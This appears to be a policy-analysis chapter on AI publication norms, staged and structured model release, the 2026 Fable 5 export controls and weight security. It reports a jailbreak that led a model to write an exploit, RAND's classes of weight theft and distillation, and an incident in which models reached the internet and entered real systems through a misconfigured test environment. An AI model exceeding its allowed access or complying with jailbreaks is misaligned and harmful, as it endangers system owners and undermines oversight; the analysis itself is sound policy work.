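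- compulsory statements of broader impact
- publication of expected results before a project starts
- peer review with stricter requirements for riskier papers

For the last of these, the institute sketched a scoring system. Each possible harm gets a weight for its severity, and each reviewer scores its likelihood from 0 to 5. The system multiplies each weight by its score, adds the products, and averages the totals across reviewers. A paper whose average exceeds a set threshold could be rejected, sent to outside experts for further review, or made subject to stricter conditions.

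Adding risk scores together can make several minor harms outweigh a severe one. Suppose reviewers multiply each harm's weight by its likelihood. A paper that could help someone make a pathogen, with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 1, scores 10. Another paper with three minor privacy problems, each with a weight of 2 and a likelihood of 4, scores 24. With a threshold of 20, the panel would block the second paper and approve the first. It could avoid this by also setting a limit for any single severe harm.

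The institute's proposed public list of rejected papers would help outsiders check for bias in the decisions, but it would also show attackers which papers experts considered most dangerous.

Strict conference review might also drive risky work into what the institute calls a "black market". It thinks this is unlikely, because academics need respected publications to advance their careers. But researchers can post a paper online before any conference reviews it, and a later rejection doesn't remove it. Conference review therefore can't replace a check inside the university or company.

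### What conferences require in 2026

The main machine-learning conferences ask authors to consider harm but mostly let them decide whether and how to publish. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, required a broader impact statement in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. The checklist is still compulsory, and NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that they needn't include a section on broader impacts but should consider possible harms. Under its code of ethics, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and should follow the owner's disclosure procedure when they expose a security flaw. The code excludes research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Penalties include revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' employers.

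ICLR, another leading conference, requires a statement about the use of AI in preparing a paper but only recommends an ethics statement. It describes its code of ethics as a set of principles rather than prescriptive rules. Under the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, ACL Rolling Review expects language researchers to discuss the limitations of their work and its possible effects on society, good or bad.

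Some rules push authors towards disclosure. NeurIPS expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce the results, and ICML (2026) says it will consider reproducibility and the availability of code in its decisions. ICML also publishes the original submission of every accepted paper alongside the final version, so a dangerous detail in the submission will be published even if the author removes it after acceptance.

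### Companies

Companies have commercial reasons to publish as well as to withhold. Papers attract staff, and free software can make a company's tools the standard others build on. But a paper can give rivals a valuable method. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most modern AI models, and published it in 2017. Google was late to exploit it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

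In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than rivals, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

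These accounts all depend on one newspaper's report. The tighter rules are fairly well established because DeepMind defended them, saying it was balancing its commitment to research with strategic and competitive interests. The claim that DeepMind suppressed unflattering results rests on the scientists' word.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the research software company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used it. Her company builds AI for scientists, so it has an interest in DeepMind's openness, but an embargo still disadvantages people who had no part in Google's competition with OpenAI.

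### Universities

Universities are badly suited to keeping secrets. A doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read, and a young academic needs publications to get a job. Research groups include visitors and students from many countries, and people leave every year. Few groups have security staff, and many share computers with other departments.

US policy also protects open publication. In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the government should classify federally funded fundamental research at a university if national security requires control over it. Otherwise agencies may not restrict its conduct or reporting unless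 a statute allows it. The national security adviser Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed the policy in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

The directive restrains the government and doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A professor may keep a result private, and a university may accept a company's money on restrictive terms. But US export rules exempt the results of fundamental research that researchers are free to publish and intend to, and the work may lose that exemption if a university lets a sponsor forbid publication. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in the same laboratory may then require an export licence. A short review by the sponsor to protect patents or remove its own confidential information is usually acceptable.

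A university can fairly easily delay a paper for a few months if the delay is its own choice, but it is much less able to keep a result secret for years.

### A non-profit that stopped publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, tried a much stricter policy. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

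MIRI was looking for a clearer basic understanding of how intelligent systems work. Unlike a company, it had no product to protect, but Soares thought that such an understanding might also help people build more powerful systems. He wanted researchers to follow ideas without worrying at each step about whether they were safe to share. Secrecy would also save them the time of explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

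The policy had drawbacks, which MIRI acknowledged. It made recruitment and collaboration harder, and outside researchers couldn't correct mistakes in work they hadn't seen. Donors had to judge the organisation largely by its past publications and by how much they trusted its staff.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research directions behind its nondisclosure policy had largely failed, meaning that its senior researchers no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main focus. In 2024 it put policy work and public communication ahead of research. The failure of that research doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, since plenty of open research programmes fail too. Outsiders can't tell whether critics would have found the problem sooner, or whether the unpublished ideas were ever dangerous. A group that withholds almost everything could at least pay a few independent experts to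 read its work in confidence each year.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then still purely a non-profit, began AI's best-known experiment in cautious publication when it announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text in fluent English. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a paper but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters.

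It then adopted a staged release, which means making a model or finding available in steps, with time between them to look for harm. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it gave selected research groups the larger versions so they could study misuse and detection.

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The research by OpenAI and its partners covered misuse, credibility and detection:

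- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their own ideology.
- A Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small final step as a reason to release the full model.
- OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector to work alone.

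Critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and encouraged alarming headlines. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). Others objected that governments and large companies could afford to train their own copy, so the policy mainly hurt academics who couldn't. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

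The replica weakened the case for OpenAI's last delay, because anyone could download a comparable model for more than two months before the official release and no obvious wave of abuse followed. The model may have been too weak to be worth abusing, or people may not have noticed the abuse. In either case, the lack of visible harm doesn't show that the staged release prevented any. A clearer benefit of the staged release was that outside groups researched misuse while the largest model was still private.

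### Whether safety is a pretext

Critics often suspect that a company citing safety is really protecting its business. Partnership on AI listed this among the ways publication norms could go wrong.

A developer might delay publication by six months because it is worried about rivals or because it wants to give defenders time, so the delay alone is poor evidence of either motive. Evidence helps distinguish the two only if one motive would produce it more often than the other.

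What a company withholds helps show whether safety is its reason. If it is, the company should hold back attack details even when they have no commercial value, and publish harmless methods even when rivals would like them. An unflattering comparison between two chatbots gives attackers very little, so suppressing it, as DeepMind allegedly did, looks like reputation management. The motive for holding back work on OpenAI's weaknesses is less clear, because OpenAI might have needed time to fix them.

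A company's reasons for delaying publication are also easier to judge if you know who sees the work in private and what ends the delay. A company concerned about misuse has reason to show the work to people who can reduce the harm, including some at rival companies, and to publish when a defence is ready. If a company shows the work only to its product teams and publishes after the product launch, a commercial motive is more likely. A company that withholds a paper for safety also needs to explain why it sells the same capability to anyone, though it may be able to monitor customers in a way it can't monitor readers.

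By these standards, OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 looks mostly sincere, though the company may also have wanted publicity. OpenAI shared the model with outside researchers, explained its reasons, released every size of the model within nine months, and had no product based on GPT-2 to protect. With GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access, giving both revenue and control over misuse as reasons. It would be wrong to call the concern about misuse a pretext, since OpenAI stated both motives, as it did again with GPT-4.

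A company could make its motives easier to check by recording a separate reason for each omission at the time it decides, and letting an outside reviewer read the record. Partnership on AI suggested a related rule for academic papers, that authors report any changes their company made.

### A method that helps both sides

Suppose a university team with a federal grant is trying to remove dangerous knowledge from models and finds a way to locate the weights that store a model's knowledge of a subject. Scaling those weights down removes most of that knowledge and leaves other skills nearly intact, but scaling them up makes the model better at the subject, which could be the design of pathogens.

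The initial screening flagged the project because of its subject. The team therefore tested the strengthening effect only on brewing chemistry, and kept the code for those tests separate. The team now asks a biosecurity specialist from another university and a machine-learning researcher with no stake in the paper to read the draft.

The readers apply the offence-defence factors and notice that an attacker needs a copy of the weights. Closed models are therefore fairly safe from this method unless someone steals them. Open-weight models are vulnerable, but their developers could remove the dangerous knowledge from their next models before release. Telling these developers early would keep the number of vulnerable models from growing.

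The team would like to publish the method for removing knowledge and omit the method for strengthening it. The omission is useful only if readers can't easily work out the second method from the first, and it protects nobody if strengthening just means reversing a sign in the code. The team can test this by giving the shortened draft to a capable student who hasn't seen the research, along with an AI coding assistant and two weeks to reconstruct the missing method.

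If the student fails, the team should submit the shortened paper with working code for removal. This can still meet a conference's demand for reproducible results, because the paper reports only removal. The team must cut the other half before the first submission because of ICML's rule about publishing original submissions. It should also tell open-weight developers privately that strengthening is possible.

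If the student succeeds, the team should delay the whole paper and send it to those developers and to a government testing institute. It shouldn't sign a contract that gives any of them control over publication, because the university could then lose its export exemption. ICML doesn't make submissions public during review, so the review period provides some of the delay as long as the team doesn't post the paper online. The team can publish a hash to protect the doctoral student's claim to the discovery.

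It would be reasonable for the team to set a first limit of four months and to publish earlier if another group releases the same method. When the four months are up, the team should ask the developers what they have done. If several are about to release models with the knowledge removed, waiting a few more weeks may be worthwhile. If none has started, further delay is unlikely to protect anyone, and the team should publish.

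## Deciding how widely to release a model

A developer can let millions of people use a model without giving any of them a copy, which it can't do with a research paper. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains this by treating a model as both information and a tool. The information is a file of weights that people can inspect, copy and pass on. When run on a suitable computer, the model is a tool that can write an essay or find a software flaw. Structured access means letting people use the tool through a service the developer controls, without giving them the weights.

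Withholding part of the information seldom blocks bad uses while allowing good ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. Its makers at Microsoft published the model in 2019 without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate any replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies.

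Offering a model as a service allows finer control over its use. Shevlane calls limits on who may use a model, and for what, "use controls". A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could refuse customers who want to use the model that way. The developer also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because use controls fail if a customer can retrain the model without them or train a copy on its outputs.

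### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges five years of releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. It treats who gets access as partly separate from the technical form of access. The table below combines the two and adds fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples).

| Level | What outsiders can learn | What the developer can monitor or withdraw | Who is excluded |
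|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | What the developer chooses to announce | Everything | Everyone outside |
| Named partners | How the model performs on the partners' own work | All use, and any partner's access | Everyone the developer didn't invite |
| Vetted users | What qualified people find when they probe it | Use by identified people, and each account | People who can't prove who they are or what they do |
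| Public service | How it answers almost any request, with safeguards on | Requests and answers, if it keeps records; the whole service | People who can't pay or connect, and those whose work the safeguards block |
| Fine-tuning access | How further training changes it | The examples users submit, and the altered model | People whose training the developer rejects |
| Open weights | How it works inside, and what it does without safeguards | Nothing on other people's machines | People without powerful enough computers |
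| Open weights with data and code | Also what it learned from and how the developer trained it | Nothing on other people's machines | People who can't afford to repeat the training |

Outsiders can learn more from a service than its owner intends. Solaiman notes that EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running its testing software on them through OpenAI's paid service. A developer can also allow deeper study. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program for examining the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. The researcher would still need the developer's permission.

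### Why the weights should come last

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back or watch what people do with them. The developer may learn a month later that the model has a dangerous skill, or someone may build a tool that makes a harmless skill dangerous. Researchers have tried to stop users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, for instance by encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone alters them. But Shevlane calls control over software on someone else's computer an "uphill struggle".

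Letting only approved people download a model's weights only partly limits their spread, because any of those people can pass them on. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a service first and release the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

A developer should make reversible choices first, as long as it can learn something from them. Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring 60 units of benefit over a year, with a 20% chance of causing 400 units of harm. Releasing now has an expected value of 60 − (0.2 × 400), or −20. If three months of testing would reveal whether the harm is real, the developer could wait, lose 15 units of benefit, and release the model only if it is safe. The expected value of waiting is then 0.8 × 45, or 36. If the possible harm were only 50 units, releasing now would be better, with an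 expected value of 50. Waiting also gains nothing if the tests can't detect the harm.

Before releasing a model's weights, the developer has to remove the safeguards from a copy itself and measure what that copy can do, because the danger of open weights comes mostly from people who remove the safeguards. A period without incidents as a public service is poor evidence that the weights are safe to release, since it only shows what people do with the safeguards on. The developer should also decide separately whether to release the data and code, because they let others build a different version from scratch.

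### The case for open weights

Supporters of open models often make ownership their first argument. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. None of them needed permission, and Mozilla's chief technology officer says none could have rented what they built.

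Local control also matters to businesses because it lets them keep confidential data on their own machines and avoid a supplier's price rises. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that when Anthropic retired two models, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

Competition is another argument for open release. Mozilla's September 2026 edition put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Users can also fix an open model without waiting for its developer, or adapt it to a job the developer never considered. Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

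The argument from independent study is strongest for releases that include data and code, because outsiders who have only the weights cannot check the training data for bias or copied work. More than 1,000 researchers built the language model BLOOM in the open, with working groups on topics ranging from its data to its carbon footprint. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

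Many supporters of open release also fear concentrated power. Shevlane answers that a person who downloads a model can use it but doesn't gain any control over how others use it. He also doubts that the weak would gain most, since an employee can't turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. This is a fair reply in principle, but companies still make most of these decisions. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to one model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

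### The case for withholding the most capable weights

The argument for withholding applies to far fewer models. Criminals have no use for a cassava model, but a small number of hostile users could do great harm with a model that can break into most companies, and its developer couldn't see them or cut them off. Defenders also need time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

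This argument weakens as other developers catch up. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding another mostly inconveniences honest users. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) reports that open-weight models were at least three months behind in late 2026.

Withholding a model also creates a risk. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that a uniquely capable model is a more tempting target for thieves, and quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that a private company now has powerful ways to break into almost every software project people have heard of.

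### What developers chose in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, among them Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By early June it had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people.

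Choosing partners whose software many people use makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people quickly. But it leaves out small organisations with few users, and independent researchers who might have found flaws the partners missed.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public received Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. Anthropic still used this arrangement for version 5.2 in November, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

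Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The first, for defensive work, is open to individuals who show a government identity document. The second covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or, with further approval, its clients' systems, with a limit of 75 people per organisation. The third covers attack tests on systems such as power grids, with a limit of 25 people. Anthropic reviews applications for the third level together with the US government. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what members do, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

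Independent researchers can't get the tools for offensive testing, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get them only if it has existed for a year and employs at least two certified testers.

OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" on its scale for cyber danger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, the defensive half of its programme for vetted users. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that the other half, Daybreak Red, also covers offensive work.

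OpenAI also has a commercial reason to decide who gets these functions, because it regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Its written safety framework covers how capable a model is but doesn't specify who may use it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. Three days after delaying Astra in August, OpenAI released a different model to vetted users, having trained it to refuse fewer risky cyber requests.

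Other developers continued to publish weights. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a computer with one graphics card, and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised to let the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. The French company Mistral released its latest models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people use and alter them freely. In China, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models that Business Standard describes as rivalling the top American systems.

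Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models during the summer and decided against it. The Trump administration also told developers that it wouldn't put such models through its voluntary safety tests. Open-weight models may therefore get less official scrutiny than models a company can switch off, even though their release can't be undone.

### The June 2026 export controls

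The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about this, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

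The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the model's release, and took effect immediately. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't identify foreign nationals in real time. A developer that had already verified its users might have been able to keep serving some of them.

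Anthropic then tested whether other models could produce the same results as the jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the company's own small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but officials could easily have repeated the test. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

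White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's leading models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and the officials settled for less. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

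The episode shows that the US government can stop a private release within hours, but that this power is blunt. A legal technology firm with developers in Canada sued over the loss of access, and four members of Congress from both parties asked for the order's legal basis. But an order that lasts 18 days can end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

The government may not need an order to limit a release. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organisations that officials had vetted. OpenAI agreed, though it hadn't planned any such limit. A developer that has just seen a rival lose its main product has good reason to treat a request as an order. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process set out in law. Developers would then at least know in advance what evidence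 could stop a release.

### Choosing a level for one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at repairing and attacking software. It could give the model to 30 named partners, offer a public service with safeguards while giving vetted users the model's full abilities, or publish the weights.

The developer first compares the new model with models that attackers can already download. On 40 realistic attack tasks, the new model completes 28 and the best open-weight model completes 12. Outside testers then spend two weeks attacking the safeguarded version and complete 13 of the tasks. When the developer retrains a copy to remove the safeguards, that copy completes 28 again.

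These results favour the public service. An ordinary user who attacks the safeguards can do little more than they could with a model that is free to download, while publishing the weights would let everyone complete the other 16 tasks. The developer should still check which tasks make up the 13, since one new way into a power grid matters more than ten into a small website. It should also give the named partners the model first, so they can fix the flaws it finds in their software.

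Other facts would lead to a different choice:

| If the developer learned that | It should choose | Because |
|---|---|---|
| One easy prompt unlocks 25 of the 40 tasks | Named partners, until it has a fix | The public version would be nearly as dangerous as the unprotected one |
| The best open-weight model completes 27 tasks | Open weights | Attackers would gain little, and defenders could run it privately |
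| It can't keep records of what users do | Named partners | It couldn't detect misuse and cut off the account |
| Most of the organisations at risk can't send data to outside servers | The public service, plus copies on a few closely guarded sites | Open weights would help these defenders but would arm attackers too |

The developer could judge a jailbreak by the four criteria Anthropic proposed after the June episode: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. The easy prompt in the table scores high on the first three. If it is already circulating online, it also scores high on the fourth, and the developer should restrict the service that day.

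The developer should also help defenders who cannot pass the vetting, such as a small water company with no security staff to apply. Anthropic lets approved firms use its models on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer receives only finished work and never gives the model instructions. An approved firm could therefore repair the water company's software without giving anyone there a tool for attacks.

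The developer should repeat the comparison every three months. When a model that anyone can download completes nearly all of the 28 tasks, the developer can publish its own model's weights with little added risk.

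## Protecting secrets that pass through many organisations

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to give other organisations some access to the weights or the model. A cloud company usually stores the weights, contractors and testers use the model before the public does, and any employee who knows how the developer trained it can leave with that knowledge. Thieves can take the weights, staff can leak the methods, and rivals can copy the model's behaviour. A defence against one of these losses may not prevent the others.

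### Weights, methods and outputs

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and can remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, which slows theft. If the developer's system lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the building, a thief needs 200 days to remove a two-terabyte file.

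A training method may be short enough to explain in a sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes experts' warnings that some of the most valuable ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Whoever hears the idea still needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they train. Limits on data transfer don't prevent such leaks, so the developer has to limit how many people know the whole method.

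Distillation is a way to copy a model without breaking in. The copier opens an account, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The copy is usually imperfect, but encryption and guards can't prevent distillation, because the developer is selling the answers.

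A developer can limit how much each account may ask, look for accounts whose questions resemble a training set, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures also affect honest customers, since a large business may send millions of similar requests. Someone copying a model can also spread their questions over many accounts and several developers' services, which is one reason rival developers share information about copying.

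### From the developer to the departing employee

Protection starts inside the developer. Under the rule of least access, each employee can open only what the job requires. Separation of duties means that nobody can both request a copy of the model weights and approve the request. The developer should also log each use of the weights and keep the weights on servers. Although this last rule is basic, a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an employee material from a project she has no permission to see.

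The cloud host stores the weights and runs them. Encryption protects the stored weights, and the developer can keep the key, but ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights before they can calculate with them. Confidential computing does the calculation inside a protected part of the processor that the host's staff can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, though RAND judged in 2024 that it wasn't ready for everyday use. The contract should specify who may enter the data centre, how quickly the host must report a break-in, and when it must delete old copies.

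Data contractors see unreleased models, and the instructions they receive show what the developer is trying to improve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through Anthropic's human feedback platforms used models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. The setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging, so Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts. It found no clearly concerning misuse.

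On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models they weren't assigned. For about two weeks these included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took any weights, but a key to an unfiltered model gives its holder much of what someone stealing the weights would want, for as long as the key works. Keys that expired after a day and opened only the model needed for a task would have reduced the exposure.

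Outside testers often need a model with its safeguards off. The developer can let them work in a secure room or on machines it controls, so they see the outputs but never hold the model file. If the tester supplies the machines, the developer depends on the tester to configure them properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a misconfigured third-party test environment led to three incidents in which the company's models reached the internet and entered real computer systems.

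Most business customers receive only outputs, which exposes the developer to distillation. A customer that runs the model on its own premises also has the weights. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts one, and arguably two, leading models whose weights had permanently leaked, citing this case and the 2023 leak of a Meta model. The Mistral copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that shows which customer received it. A watermark can identify the source of a leak but can't reverse it. Sealed hardware that runs the model without revealing the weights offers more protection.

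A departing employee keeps whatever she remembers. The developer can close her accounts on her last day, collect her devices and remind her of her NDA, but California, where many of these companies are headquartered, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a rival. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

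Some employees take documents as well as what they remember. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Prosecutors said he had pasted text from Google's files into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

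A contract can require any of these holders to delete the material when the work ends, but the developer can rarely check that they did. Giving them access that expires is therefore safer than giving them a copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from governments, security firms and AI companies and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine classes. Attackers can run their own code on the developer's machines, steal passwords, break the system that controls access, or find a way around it. They can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, a class in which RAND includes distillation. They can also eavesdrop, enter the building, compromise a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. Strength against one class doesn't make up for weakness against another, just as guarding one server well is little use if someone has left a second copy of the weights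 on an unguarded one.

RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker each should withstand. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Scale of the attack | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
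| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Approval by several people, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Limits built into hardware on data leaving, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security |

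RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The levels depend on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about limiting the flow of data out of the system. Some called this extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND suspects that its assessments understate the danger, because most of the attacks by well-resourced states that its experts knew of had never become public.

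Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to training methods. A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to want its weights than its methods may choose, for example, level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods.

### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It recommends stronger security for the industry as a whole, and thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with SL4 once a model can replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research.

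Anthropic won't commit to following that recommendation if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. This argument has some force for security, because a thief who can't get one company's weights may steal a rival's that are nearly as good. But Anthropic's position also means that outsiders can learn little from the industry's recommended level about the protection that any company has in place.

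Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. That work was incomplete in August 2026. Monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to a reading of Anthropic's latest risk report by the security blog ai.rud.is (2026). Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses RAND's levels in its security recommendations.

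Outside assessments find very little public evidence that AI companies protect their model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. For weight security, they looked for documents showing that a company protected its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

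These scores measure disclosure up to the end of 2024, so a well-protected company that kept quiet about its defences would also score zero. Some of the 16 companies barely train models, and Meta, which scored zero, was then publishing the weights of its main models. A low score doesn't show that a company is easy to steal from, but it means the public has to trust what the company says about its security. Even a fairly open developer publishes little. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was more than 100 pages long, and about two of those pages covered weight security.

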